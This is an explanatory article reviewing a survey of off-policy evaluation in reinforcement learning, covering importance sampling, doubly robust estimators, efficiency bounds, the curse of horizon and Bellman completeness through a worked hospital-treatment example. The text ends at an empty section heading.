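# "A Review of Off-Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning" by Masatoshi Uehara, Chengchun Shi and Nathan Kallus

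## What is off-policy evaluation, and how do its three basic estimators work?

Off-policy evaluation estimates how well one decision rule would perform, using data recorded under a different rule. For example, a hospital with years of records on how its doctors prescribed a drug might want to know what cure rate a new prescribing rule would bring before using it on any patient. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning concerned with choosing actions to maximise reward over time, a policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The behaviour policy produced the records, and the evaluation policy is the one under study. The goal is to estimate the evaluation policy's value, which is its expected total reward. Off-policy evaluation matters most where a trial run would be expensive, risky or unethical, as in medicine, education and robotics.

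*A Review of Off-Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning* (Uehara, Shi and Kallus, 2022) surveys the methods for doing this and the accuracy they can reach. Masatoshi Uehara was then a doctoral student at Cornell, Chengchun Shi taught statistics at the London School of Economics (LSE), and Nathan Kallus taught operations research at Cornell Tech. They posted the preprint on arXiv on 13 December 2022. *Statistical Science* accepted the paper on 18 March 2025 and published it in August 2026 (volume 41, number 3). They say they wrote the review because two communities had been working on the same problem, often without knowing of each other's publications. Statisticians studied it as the evaluation of treatment rules, usually with only a few treatment stages, while computer scientists studied it for robots, games and ride-hailing fleets, where decisions number in the hundreds or continue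 indefinitely. The formulas below follow the preprint, and the journal's text may differ in places. LSE's repository keeps the accepted manuscript closed until 2100.

### One decision and three assumptions

The review starts with a single decision per patient, a setting called a contextual bandit. Each record holds a state $s$ (what the doctor knew), an action $a$ (what the doctor did) and a reward $r$ (what happened).

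Suppose half of a hospital's patients have a mild form of a disease and half have a severe form. A drug cures 90% of mild cases and 50% of severe ones. Doctors gave it to 20% of mild patients and 80% of severe patients. The evaluation policy is to always give the drug, and a cure counts as a reward of 1. The value of that policy is then 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.70. Averaging the outcomes of the treated patients gives 0.58, because four in five of them were severe cases.

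Deriving 0.70 from the records requires three assumptions. One is positivity, which requires that any action the evaluation policy might take in a situation also had some chance of being taken there under the behaviour policy. If the doctors had never treated a mild case, the cure rate among treated mild patients could be anything from 0 to 1, so the policy's value could be anywhere between 0.25 and 0.75. More records of the same sort would not narrow that range. The review uses a weak version of the assumption, which doesn't require the doctors to have ever withheld the drug, because the evaluation policy never withholds it.

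Consistency requires that a patient's recorded reward is the one that the recorded action would produce for that patient, whatever treatment other patients receive. A contagious disease violates this assumption. If treating half the ward also protects the other half from infection, cure rates from a half-treated ward do not carry over to a ward where everyone takes the drug.

Unconfoundedness requires that, among patients with the same recorded state, the doctor's choice of treatment was unrelated to how each patient would have fared under each treatment. Randomised trials satisfy this by design. If the hospital's file left out severity, an analyst would get 0.58 and could not detect the error from the file.

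Reinforcement-learning papers often leave the last two assumptions unstated because they start from a mathematical model of the environment in which both hold. Rawat (2026) points out in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* that the label "off-policy" means only that the two policies differ and does not imply either assumption.

### Importance sampling

Uehara and colleagues present three estimators, and Ouyang, Gong and Bondell (2026), in *Bayesian Inference of Contextual Bandit Policies via Empirical Likelihood*, still divide the field in the same way. Importance sampling reweights each recorded reward by how much likelier the evaluation policy was to take the recorded action:

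$$\hat J_{\text{IS}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\pi_e(a_i \mid s_i)}{\pi_b(a_i \mid s_i)}\, r_i$$

Here $\pi_e$ is the evaluation policy, $\pi_b$ the behaviour policy and $n$ the number of patients. A treated mild patient had a 20% chance of treatment and would have a 100% chance under the new rule, so the weight is 1/0.2 = 5. A treated severe patient gets a weight of 1/0.8 = 1.25, and an untreated patient gets 0. If 1,000 patients match the percentages exactly, 500 are mild and 500 are severe. Doctors treated 100 of the mild patients and cured 90, which contributes 90 × 5 = 450. They treated 400 of the severe patients and cured 200, which contributes 200 × 1.25 = 250. The estimate is therefore (450 + 250)/1,000 = 0.70.

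With known weights, this estimator is unbiased, meaning it is right on average over repeated samples, but the estimate from a single sample can be far off. Suppose that by chance the doctors treated 110 mild patients instead of 100, and again cured 90% of them. The estimate rises to 0.745, although the drug worked as well as before. In a tiny sample, the estimated cure rate can even exceed 100%. If three of ten patients are treated mild cases and all three recover, they alone contribute 15/10, so the estimate is at least 150%.

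One remedy is to divide by the sum of the weights instead of by $n$:

$$\hat J_{\text{NIS}} = \frac{\sum_i w_i r_i}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad w_i = \frac{\pi_e(a_i \mid s_i)}{\pi_b(a_i \mid s_i)}$$

In the sample with 110 treated mild patients, the weights sum to 1,050, and this self-normalised estimate is 745/1,050, or about 0.71. It is a weighted average of observed rewards, so it always lies within their range. It is biased, but the bias shrinks as the sample grows. Another remedy caps the weights by raising very small action probabilities to a fixed floor. This makes the estimate more stable but adds a bias that more data will not remove. With a floor of 0.25, the mild patients' weight falls from 5 to 4 and the estimate converges to 0.61.

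### The direct method

The direct method uses no weights. The analyst fits a model $\hat q(s,a)$ of the expected reward for each state and action, and averages its predictions over the actions that the evaluation policy would choose:

$$\hat J_{\text{DM}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \hat q(s_i, \pi_e), \qquad \hat q(s,\pi_e) = \sum_a \pi_e(a \mid s)\,\hat q(s,a)$$

A model that includes severity predicts 0.9 for treated mild patients and 0.5 for treated severe ones, which gives an average of 0.70 over all patients. A model that leaves severity out predicts 0.58 for everybody, so the estimate is 0.58 however many records the hospital has. Dudík, Erhan and colleagues (2015), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization*, attribute this weakness to the fact that analysts usually fit the reward model without regard to the evaluation policy. The model may then be most accurate for combinations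 of patient and treatment that are rare under that policy. In the hospital, the model is fitted to four severe patients for every mild one, but the new rule would treat equal numbers of each.

In return, the direct method is less noisy and can work with less complete data. Importance sampling needs the ratio of the two policies' probabilities to stay bounded for every state and action, while a linear reward model needs only enough variation in the features it uses. For example, someone who is confident that the cure rate rises in a straight line with the dose can fit that line to data from low and high doses and use it to estimate the cure rate at middle doses. Without data from the middle doses to check the straight-line assumption there, that confidence needs some other basis.

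The two methods can overlap. Uehara and colleagues cite Kang and Schafer's direct method, which fits the reward model by regression, weighting each observation by its importance weight. In the example, even the model that leaves out severity gives 0.70 with this weighting, because a weighted fit of a single constant is the self-normalised average.

### The doubly robust estimator

The doubly robust estimator starts from the model's prediction and uses the weights to correct it:

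$$\hat J_{\text{DR}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\hat q(s_i,\pi_e) + \frac{\pi_e(a_i \mid s_i)}{\hat\pi_b(a_i \mid s_i)}\,\{r_i - \hat q(s_i,a_i)\}\right]$$

The hat on $\hat\pi_b$ marks an estimate of the behaviour policy, which is needed in the common case where the true probabilities weren't recorded. The term in braces is the model's error on a patient whose outcome was recorded. The estimator reduces to importance sampling if the model is set to zero everywhere, and to the direct method if the weights are set to zero.

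We can combine the faulty reward model, which predicts 0.58 for everyone, with the correct weights. Treated mild patients do 0.32 better than predicted, make up 10% of all patients and have a weight of 5, so they add 0.10 × 5 × 0.32 = 0.16. Treated severe patients do 0.08 worse than predicted, make up 40% and have a weight of 1.25, so they subtract 0.40 × 1.25 × 0.08 = 0.04. The estimate is 0.58 + 0.16 − 0.04 = 0.70.

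In the reverse case, the reward model includes severity, but the analyst notices only that doctors treated half of all patients and sets both weights to 2. The model's errors average zero within each group, so the correction averages zero even with the wrong weights, and the estimate is again 0.70. If the reward model omits severity and the weights are also wrong, the mild patients add 0.064, the severe patients subtract 0.064, and the estimate stays at 0.58. Double robustness means that the estimator is consistent (it approaches the true value as data accumulate) if at least one of the reward model and the behaviour-policy model is right.

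Dudík and colleagues concede that in practice quite often neither is right. What matters then is how the two faults combine, and for the "always treat" policy the large-sample bias is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\pi_b(s)}{\hat\pi_b(s)} - 1\right)\bigl(q(s) - \hat q(s)\bigr)\right]$$

where $\pi_b(s)$ is the true chance of treatment, $q(s)$ the true cure rate under treatment, and the hats mark the estimates. Each group's bias is a product of two errors. For mild patients in the doubly faulty case it is (0.4 − 1) × 0.32 = −0.192, and for severe patients (1.6 − 1) × (−0.08) = −0.048. The average is −0.12, exactly the gap between 0.58 and 0.70. Large errors in both parts therefore leave the estimate no better than the naive average, but small ones nearly cancel out of the answer. If the treatment probabilities are off by 10% and the predicted cure rates by 0.10, the bias is only about 0.01.

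### The best accuracy any estimator can reach

Several estimators converge on 0.70, so the choice among them turns on how much data each one needs. The efficiency bound is the smallest large-sample variance, scaled by the number of patients, that any regular estimator can have. "Regular" excludes tricks such as always answering 0.70, which is unbeatable in this hospital and useless in the next: a regular estimator's behaviour must not change abruptly when the true probabilities shift slightly. For a single decision, with no assumed formula for the rewards or the behaviour policy, the bound is

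$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_b}\left[\left(\frac{\pi_e(a\mid s)}{\pi_b(a\mid s)}\right)^2 \mathrm{Var}(r \mid s,a)\right] + \mathrm{Var}\left[q(s,\pi_e)\right]$$

The left-hand term is the random variation in individual outcomes, multiplied by the squared weights. The variance of the cure outcome is 0.09 among treated mild patients and 0.25 among treated severe ones, so the term equals 0.1 × 25 × 0.09 + 0.4 × 1.5625 × 0.25 = 0.381. The right-hand term is the variation due to which patients turn up, and equals 0.04. The total is 0.421. Mild patients account for more than half of it, even though their outcomes are more predictable, because so few of them received the drug. If the doctors had already been treating everyone, the total would be 0.21, so in this hospital even the best possible estimator needs twice as much data when the data come from a different policy. In a sequence of decisions, such weights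 multiply together, and the extra data needed can grow very fast with the number of steps.

Importance sampling with known weights has a variance of 2.07, about five times the bound. The excess arises because importance sampling is equivalent to a doubly robust estimator whose reward model predicts 0 for everyone, so every cure is a prediction error that the weights magnify. Jeunen and Gupta (2026), in *Additive Control Variates Dominate Self-Normalisation in Off-Policy Evaluation*, prove that in large samples self-normalising is equivalent to predicting the policy's own value for everyone. They also derive the best single constant to predict, which here is about 0.88. This is close to the mild patients' 0.9 because those patients have the largest weights.

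| Estimator, with known weights | Predicted cure rate | Variance per patient | Estimate when doctors treated 110 mild patients | Patients needed for a standard error of 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling | 0 | 2.07 | 0.745 | 5,200 |
| Doubly robust, model without severity | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.716 | 1,570 |
| Self-normalised importance sampling | 0.70 (in effect) | 0.51 | 0.710 | 1,270 |
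| Best single constant | 0.88 | 0.44 | 0.701 | 1,100 |
| Doubly robust, correct model | 0.9 mild, 0.5 severe | 0.42 | 0.700 | 1,050 |

Any sensible prediction provides most of the gain. Even the faulty model reduces the data needed by more than two thirds, and the weights still remove its bias. Jeunen and Gupta recommend the best constant over self-normalisation once a modest amount of data is available, but consider self-normalisation a convenient default for very small samples. Their result is asymptotic and assumes bounded weights.

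The figure of 2.07 applies only when the analyst uses the true treatment probabilities. Estimating them from the same records works better. In the sample where doctors treated 110 of 500 mild patients, the observed treatment rate is 22%, so the weight drops from 5 to about 4.55 and the estimate returns to 0.70. *Demystifying the Paradox of Importance Sampling with an Estimated History-Dependent Behavior Policy* (Zhou, Hanna and colleagues, 2025) explains that dividing by observed frequencies is algebraically the same as adding the doubly robust correction, with each group's average reward as the model. In the hospital, importance sampling with weights counted separately for mild and severe patients therefore attains the bound of 0.421. Zhou and colleagues also find that estimated weights can increase the bias in small samples. Uehara and colleagues note that the bound is the same whether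 or not the analyst knows the behaviour policy, so ignoring the true probabilities loses no precision in large samples.

### Sample splitting and the n<sup>−1/4</sup> condition

With two severity levels, an analyst can fit both parts by counting. Real records hold dozens of variables, so analysts usually use flexible methods such as random forests or neural networks, which can overfit. If the reward model reproduces every treated patient's outcome exactly, the error $r - \hat q$ is zero on those same patients. The correction then vanishes, and the doubly robust estimator reduces to the direct method, with its bias uncorrected.

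Sample splitting prevents this by fitting the models on some patients and applying the formula to others. In cross-fitting, for example, the analyst randomly divides 1,000 patients into five groups of 200, fits $\hat q$ and $\hat\pi_b$ on four groups, computes the estimate on the fifth, and repeats this until each group has been held out once. Averaging the five results uses every patient's data. The older alternative was to assume that the fitted functions come from a class of limited complexity, but Kennedy (2022), in *Semiparametric doubly robust targeted double machine learning*, notes that this assumption can rule out common methods such as random forests. With splitting, this source of error becomes negligible as long as the models converge to the truth.

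How fast the two models converge still matters, because the bias depends on the product of their errors. Sampling noise in an average of $n$ records shrinks like $n^{-1/2}$, and the bias has to shrink faster than that to become negligible relative to the noise. If the reward model's error and the behaviour-policy model's error each shrink faster than $n^{-1/4}$, their product shrinks faster than $n^{-1/2}$. At 10,000 patients, $n^{-1/4}$ is 0.1 and $n^{-1/2}$ is 0.01, so two rather rough models can still give a precise estimate. Under this condition, the doubly robust estimator attains the efficiency bound, and the usual 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 1.96 standard errors is valid. For 1,000 patients in the hospital, that interval is the estimate plus or minus 0.04, compared with 0.09 for importance sampling with known weights.

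The two models need not converge at the same rate. A behaviour-policy model that converges quickly can make up for a reward model that converges slowly, and in a randomised trial, where the probabilities are known exactly, the product of the two errors is zero. Kennedy shows that if one model converges to something false, the estimate may still approach the truth, which is double robustness in the either-or sense. But it generally does so only as fast as the other model converges, and the standard confidence interval no longer applies.

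A model's error also can't always shrink as fast as $n^{-1/4}$. For a function of $d$ variables with $k$ bounded derivatives, the best achievable error shrinks like $n^{-1/(2+d/k)}$, which is faster than $n^{-1/4}$ only if $k$ is more than half of $d$. In Kennedy's example, with 50 variables and five derivatives, the rate is $n^{-1/12}$, and halving the error takes about 4,000 times as much data. As remedies, Uehara and colleagues mention deep networks, which can sometimes learn at a rate set by the data's lower intrinsic dimension, and estimators with higher-order corrections, which allow the model's error to shrink more slowly. Balakrishnan, Kennedy and Wasserman (2023), in *The Fundamental Limits of Structure-Agnostic Functional Estimation*, point out that higher-order corrections rely on the assumed smoothness itself, whereas the doubly robust estimator can use any model that predicts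 well.

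## Why do long sequences of decisions make the estimate harder, and what helps?

A doctor who adjusts a dose every week makes a sequence of decisions, and each one can change the patient's state at the next decision. One record is now a trajectory $(s_1,a_1,r_1,\ldots,s_H,a_H,r_H)$, where the horizon $H$ is the number of decisions. The value to estimate is the expected sum of $\gamma^{t-1}r_t$ over the steps, where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count.

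Uehara and colleagues use three models of such data, which differ in how much of the past can matter. In a non-Markov decision process (NMDP), the probabilities of the next state, the reward and the doctor's choice may depend on the entire history. In a time-varying Markov decision process (TMDP), those of the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action, and those of the doctor's choice only on the current state, but all these probabilities may change from week to week. A Markov decision process (MDP) adds the assumption that they are the same at every step, and the process may run forever. Statisticians who study treatment rules have usually assumed an NMDP, while computer scientists have usually assumed an MDP.

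The weights depend on the model. In an NMDP, a reward at step $t$ is weighted by the cumulative density ratio $\lambda_t$, the product of the two policies' probability ratios over all steps so far. In a TMDP, what happens after step $t$ depends only on the current state and action, so the weight can be the marginal density ratio $\mu_t(s,a)$, which measures how often the evaluation policy reaches that state and action relative to the behavior policy. It equals the average of $\lambda_t$ over all recorded histories that lead to that state and action, and this averaging removes much of the variation.

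### The curse of horizon

The efficiency bound for an NMDP is

$$V_{\text{NMDP}} = \mathrm{Var}[v_1(s_1)] + \sum_{t=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{\pi_b}\left[\gamma^{2(t-1)}\lambda_t^2\,\mathrm{Var}(r_t+\gamma v_{t+1}\mid \text{history})\right]$$

where $v_t$ is the expected future reward from step $t$ on under the evaluation policy. The TMDP bound has the same form, with $\mu_t$ in place of $\lambda_t$ and the current state and action in place of the history. Kallus and Uehara (2019), in *Double Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes*, derived the TMDP bound for general states and actions.

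Suppose there are 20 weekly choices between two actions and no discounting. Past doctors chose by flipping a fair coin each week, and the evaluation policy always picks action 1. All patients start alike, the actions do not affect their state, and each reward has a noise variance of 1. The cumulative ratio $\lambda_t$ is $2^t$ if action 1 was taken every week so far and 0 otherwise, so its mean square is $2^t$. The NMDP bound is then $2 + 4 + \dots + 2^{20} = 2{,}097{,}150$. The marginal ratio is 2 if action 1 was taken this week and 0 otherwise, so its mean square is 2 and the TMDP bound is 40. With 10,000 trajectories, the best achievable standard error is about 14.5 under the NMDP model and 0.06 under the TMDP model.

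About 5,000 of the trajectories have action 1 in week 20, but only about one such dataset in a hundred contains any trajectory with action 1 in all 20 weeks. An analyst who assumes an NMDP must allow the last week's reward to depend on the exact combination of all 20 actions, so trajectories with action 1 in only some of the weeks cannot replace the missing ones. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, use nearly the same example to argue that importance sampling can fail on an easy problem, but the problem is easy only if the analyst assumes that the past doesn't matter.

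The exponential growth is general. Write $\eta_k$ for the two policies' probability ratio at step $k$ and $\sigma_t^2$ for the conditional variance in the NMDP bound. One factor of $\lambda_t$ converts an average under the behaviour policy into an average under the evaluation policy, and Jensen's inequality (the average of an exponential is at least the exponential of the average) does the rest:

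$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_b}[\lambda_t^2\sigma_t^2]=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_e}[\lambda_t\sigma_t^2]\ \ge\ \exp\Bigl(\sum_{k\le t}\mathbb{E}_{\pi_e}[\log\eta_k]+\mathbb{E}_{\pi_e}[\log\sigma_t^2]\Bigr)\ \ge\ C^{t}V_{\min}^2$$

The last step assumes that the average of $\log\eta_k$ is at least $\log C$ and the average of $\log\sigma_t^2$ is at least $\log V_{\min}^2$. Without discounting, the final term alone makes the bound at least $C^H V_{\min}^2$. These averages must be taken under the evaluation policy, a detail missing from the review's preprint. Under the behaviour policy, the average of $\log\eta_k$ is never positive, so $C$ could not exceed 1 and the inequality would show no growth. In the coin-flip example, $C$ is 2. Discounting multiplies each term by $\gamma^{2(t-1)}$, so the bound in that example still grows exponentially only if $\gamma$ is above about 0.71.

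For a TMDP, the same conversion uses up one factor of $\mu_t$, and the other factor is at most a constant $C'$. The remaining term is no larger than the variance of the total reward under the evaluation policy. If each reward lies between 0 and $R_{\max}$, the bound is at most $C'R_{\max}^2H^2$.

This is an improvement only if $C'$ stays moderate as the horizon grows. Suppose choosing action 2 ended the treatment. A patient treated by coin flip would then still be in treatment in week 20 and receive action 1 with probability $2^{-20}$, so $\mu_{20}$ would be as large as $\lambda_{20}$. The Markov property helps when many histories lead to the same states. An analyst can always turn an NMDP into a TMDP by defining the state as the whole history, but different histories then never lead to the same state, and the bound stays the same.

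An analyst who must assume an NMDP can still reduce the variance of importance sampling by estimating the behaviour policy, even if its probabilities are known. Zhou and colleagues show that this holds for sequences of decisions as well as single ones, and that a model of the behaviour policy that conditions on a longer history reduces the variance further, even if the doctors looked only at the current state. The drawback is a bias in small samples, and their bound on it grows exponentially with the horizon. A doubly robust estimator with a correct Q-function gains nothing from this in large samples, because it is already efficient. With marginal ratios, a longer history makes the estimate worse, because conditioning on the past turns the marginal ratio back into the cumulative one.

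### Double reinforcement learning

Kallus and Uehara's estimator for a TMDP is the doubly robust formula with marginal ratios:

$$\hat J_{\text{DRL}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sum_{t=1}^{H}\gamma^{t-1}\Bigl[\hat\mu_t\{r_t-\hat q_t(s_t,a_t)\}+\hat\mu_{t-1}\hat v_t(s_t)\Bigr],\qquad \hat\mu_0=1$$

Here $\hat q_t$ is the estimated Q-function, and $\hat v_t(s)$ is its average over the actions the evaluation policy would take in state $s$. (The powers of $\gamma$ in the preprint are inconsistent, so the ones here follow from the definition of the value.) The name refers to the two learning problems, one for the Q-functions and one for the ratios. The estimator is consistent if the estimates of either the Q-functions or the ratios are consistent. With cross-fitting over whole trajectories, it attains the TMDP bound if both sets of estimates converge faster than $n^{-1/4}$. Replacing $\hat\mu_t$ with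 $\hat\lambda_t$ gives the older doubly robust estimator for an NMDP, which is still valid in a TMDP but cannot do better than the larger NMDP bound.

In a randomised trial, the analyst knows the cumulative ratio $\lambda_t$ exactly, so Kallus and Uehara's estimator reaches the NMDP bound with any consistent estimate of the Q-function, however slowly it converges. The marginal ratio also depends on how patients' states evolve, so, unlike the ratio for a single decision, it remains unknown even when the behaviour policy is known.

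In an MDP, the law is the same at every step, so all steps can be pooled. *Efficiently Breaking the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation* (2019), by the same two authors, gives the estimator for an endless process with $\gamma$ below 1. It uses $N=nH$ records of the form (state, action, reward, next state):

$$\hat J_{\text{DRL}}=\mathbb{E}_{s_1}[\hat q(s_1,\pi_e)]+\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\hat\mu^*(s_j,a_j)\{r_j+\gamma\hat q(s_j',\pi_e)-\hat q(s_j,a_j)\}$$

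The ratio $\mu^*$ compares the data with the discounted share of time that the evaluation policy spends in each state and action. Because the error depends on $N$, one long trajectory can be enough. If the coin-flip process runs for 10,000 steps on a single patient and $\gamma$ is 0.9, the MDP bound is 200 per record, which gives a standard error of 0.14. A TMDP estimator would have to treat each step as having a separate distribution. Its bound is about 10.5 per trajectory, so the standard error with one patient is about 3.2, however long the trajectory. This matters in mobile health, where a study may follow a few patients through thousands of decisions.

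Uehara and colleagues treat the $N$ records as independent for simplicity. Records from the same patient are dependent, and the papers they cite for that case require the influence of the past to fade quickly enough. The patient also has to keep returning to the kinds of state that matter, so those results don't cover anything that happens only once.

### Estimating the Q-function and the marginal ratio

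The Q-function satisfies the Bellman equation, which equates the value of an action with the expected immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows:

$$q(s,a)=\mathbb{E}[\,r+\gamma q(s',\pi_e)\mid s,a\,]$$

Fitted Q-evaluation solves this by repeated regression. The analyst starts with any guess $\hat q$, computes $r+\gamma\hat q(s',\pi_e)$ for each record, regresses this value on the state and action to get a new $\hat q$, and repeats. With a finite horizon, one backward pass from the last step is enough. Each round is an ordinary prediction problem, so the analyst can use random forests or neural networks.

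Choosing the function that minimises the squared gap between the two sides of the equation can give the wrong function even with unlimited data. Each record contains only one next state, so its squared gap mixes the function's error with the randomness of that next state, and the amount of randomness depends on the candidate function. Minimax Q-learning avoids squaring this randomness. If $q$ is correct, then $f(s,a)\{r+\gamma q(s',\pi_e)-q(s,a)\}$ averages to zero for every test function $f$, so the analyst looks for the $q$ that minimises the average's largest deviation from zero over a class of test functions. This nested optimisation is harder to run, except in special cases such as linear functions, where it has an exact solution.

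The marginal ratio satisfies balance equations of a similar kind. In a TMDP, for every function $f$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_b}[\mu_{t-1}(s_{t-1},a_{t-1})\,f(s_t,\pi_e)]=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_b}[\mu_t(s_t,a_t)\,f(s_t,a_t)]$$

Last week's weights make the distribution of this week's states match the one the evaluation policy would produce, and this week's weights must do the same for states and actions together. The analyst can use a minimax search for weights that meet this condition for many functions $f$, without knowing the behaviour policy. If that policy is known or easy to fit, the analyst can instead regress $\lambda_{t-1}$ on $s_t$ to get the ratio for the state alone, then multiply it by $\eta_t$.

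The usual guarantees for fitted Q-evaluation require the function class to contain the true Q-function, a condition called realizability. They also require Bellman completeness, which means that applying the right-hand side of the Bellman equation to any function in the class gives another function in the class. Jiang and Xie cite a 1996 result by Tsitsiklis and Van Roy that without completeness the method can diverge, even with unlimited data and a one-parameter class that contains the true Q-function.

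A two-state example shows how repeated regression can diverge even when the function class contains the true Q-function. State A always leads to state B, B leads back to itself, and every reward is 0, so the true Q-function is 0. The class consists of functions equal to $\theta$ in A and $2\theta$ in B, which includes the truth at $\theta=0$. Half the records come from each state, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. From a current guess $\theta$, the regression target is $1.8\theta$ in both states. No function in the class has equal non-zero values in A and B, so the regression can't match the target exactly, and least squares gives a new parameter of $1.08\theta$. The parameter therefore grows by 8% each round, and a starting guess of 1 reaches about 2,200 after 100 rounds.

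The class containing only the zero function is complete, and so is the class of all functions on the two states, but this one in between is not. Enlarging a class can therefore break completeness, whereas in ordinary regression the best fit in a larger class is always at least as close to the truth. Minimax Q-learning requires the class of test functions to contain the Bellman images of the candidates. This is more convenient because adding test functions can never break the requirement, though a richer class needs more data.

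### Is completeness necessary?

Completeness isn't necessary in the two-state example. Minimax Q-learning with test functions from the same one-parameter class gives the equation $0.2\theta=0$, whose solution, $\theta=0$, is correct. If $\gamma$ were 5/6, the coefficient would be 0 and every $\theta$ would satisfy the equation. Uehara and colleagues report such invertibility conditions for linear models, and say it was unclear how to extend them to neural networks or random forests. They also report a result for general classes that assumes realizability of the marginal ratio instead of completeness.

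Foster and colleagues proved in 2021 that realizability and good coverage are not enough, so some extra condition is needed. Their proof relied on unusual data, however. According to Jia, Rakhlin and colleagues (2024) in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, the records either included situations that no policy could reach or stopped after the first two steps. Jia and colleagues then proved that the difficulty remains even with complete trajectories from a single behaviour policy. Their construction has two actions, and the number of trajectories needed grows exponentially with the horizon even though the largest marginal ratio grows only polynomially.

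The difficulty comes from states that the function class treats as alike but that lead to different next states. If there are very many states, each appears at most once in the data, so the analyst cannot learn its transitions separately and has to merge it with similar states. The merged model mixes their transitions in the proportions found in the data. In that model, the evaluation policy can move towards states that the data hardly cover, even though it would never do so in the real environment.

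Tkachuk, Szepesvári and Tan (2025), in *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Policy Evaluation in Fixed-Horizon Offline RL*, avoid this problem by assuming more about the Q-functions. They assume that every memoryless policy, one that chooses actions from the current state alone, has a Q-function linear in the same $d$ known features. If the data consist of whole trajectories and the behaviour policy is known, an error of $\varepsilon$ then requires on the order of $C_0^5H^7d^3/\varepsilon^2$ trajectories, up to logarithmic factors, where $H$ is the number of steps and $C_0$ is the largest marginal ratio that any policy can produce. This shows that a polynomial number of trajectories is enough in principle, but at 20 steps the factor $H^7$ alone is 1.28 billion.

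Li and Jiang (2026), in *Q-MMR*, keep the weak assumption that the class contains the evaluation policy's Q-function. Their method gives each record its own weight and works forward from the first step, choosing each step's weights to satisfy the balance equation above as closely as possible for all functions in the class. With probability $1-\delta$, the error is at most

$$\sum_{h=1}^{H}\hat L_h+V_{\max}\sqrt{\frac{2\log(2(H+1)/\delta)}{n}}\;\sum_{h=0}^{H}\|\hat w_h\|$$

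where $\hat L_h$ is the remaining imbalance at step $h$, $\|\hat w_h\|$ the root-mean-square weight and $V_{\max}$ the largest possible total reward. The bound does not depend on the size of the function class. This is compatible with the lower bounds because nothing keeps the weights small. For linear classes the method coincides with fitted Q-evaluation, so the instability of the two-state example can reappear as weights that grow exponentially with the horizon. The bound then remains true but is too wide to use. To promise small weights in advance, Li and Jiang need further conditions on coverage and on the stability of the recursion, and completeness is one way to secure the stability.

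van der Laan and Kallus (2026), in *Fitted Occupancy-Ratio Evaluation without Bellman Completeness*, move the assumption from the Q-function to the ratio. They estimate $\mu^*$ by a recursion in which each round restarts a share $1-\gamma$ of the weighted data from the initial states and moves the rest one step forward under the evaluation policy. The restarted share is the same whatever the current guess, and passing two distributions through the same transitions cannot increase the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them. So each round shrinks the divergence from the truth by at least the factor $\gamma$. The method also fits each new guess by minimising Kullback–Leibler divergence, so the fitting step preserves the shrinkage if the class contains the true ratio.

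Fitted Q-evaluation lacks this match because its regression weights states by how often they appear in the data, not how often the evaluation policy visits them. In the two-state example, a process that starts in A spends 10% of its discounted time in A and 90% in B. If the regression uses these percentages as weights, each round multiplies $\theta$ by 0.92 instead of 1.08, and the guesses converge to the truth.

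| Result | What the function class must contain | Data and coverage | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foster and colleagues | Q-functions of all policies | Bounded marginal ratios, but no whole trajectories | Data needed can grow with the number of states |
| Jia and colleagues | Q-function of the evaluation policy | Trajectories; marginal ratios polynomial in $H$ | Data needed can grow exponentially with $H$ |
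| Tkachuk and colleagues | Q-functions of all memoryless policies, linear in known features | Trajectories; bounded marginal ratios for every policy; known behaviour policy | Polynomial data suffice |
| Li and Jiang | Q-function of the evaluation policy | Trajectories; no coverage condition | Valid error bound, possibly very wide |
| van der Laan and Kallus | Discounted marginal ratio | $\gamma<1$; data cover the evaluation policy's starting points and next steps; ratio positive wherever there are data, with bounded or light tails | Ratio estimate converges |

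The positivity condition in the last row is restrictive because it excludes policies like the one in the coin-flip example, which never takes one of the recorded actions and so has a ratio of 0 for that action. For data with gaps in coverage, van der Laan and Kallus offer a variant that counts rewards only up to the first uncovered situation. This gives a lower bound on the policy's value if rewards cannot be negative.

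### What finite-sample theory adds

An efficiency bound describes the limit as $n$ grows while everything else stays fixed, so we can't tell from it how large $n$ has to be. With 10,000 coin-flip trajectories, typically none matches the evaluation policy beyond week 13 or 14. The cumulative weights for the last weeks are then all 0, and an analyst would compute a standard error of roughly 1 or 2 from the data, when the true figure is 14.5. The large-sample formula is correct, but 10,000 trajectories are far too few for it to apply.

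Finite-sample guarantees hold at every $n$ and show what the error depends on. Kallus and Uehara's guarantee for an NMDP begins with the efficiency bound and adds terms that vanish faster as $n$ grows, but these contain the largest one-step ratio raised to the power $H$. For a minimax estimate of the Q-function in an MDP, Jiang and Xie give an error of order

$$\frac{V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{C_\pi\log(|\mathcal F|/\delta)}{n}}$$

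where $n$ now counts single-step records, $C_\pi$ is the largest marginal ratio, and $|\mathcal F|$ is the number of functions in a class that satisfies completeness. Coverage and the richness of the class both enter explicitly. With linear functions, Jiang and Xie can replace $C_\pi$ with a weaker requirement, that the data vary enough in the direction of the evaluation policy's average features. An evaluation policy may then visit states that never occur in the data, as long as their features resemble recorded ones.

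These guarantees are usually much wider than the actual errors. In the coin-flip example, with rewards between 0 and 1, Li and Jiang's formula gives a 95% bound of about ±21 from 10,000 trajectories, for a value that must lie between 0 and 20. Reducing the bound to ±1 would take about 4.6 million trajectories. Under the TMDP efficiency bound, the standard error from 10,000 trajectories is about 0.03 or less.

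## What happens when the data leave out something that mattered?

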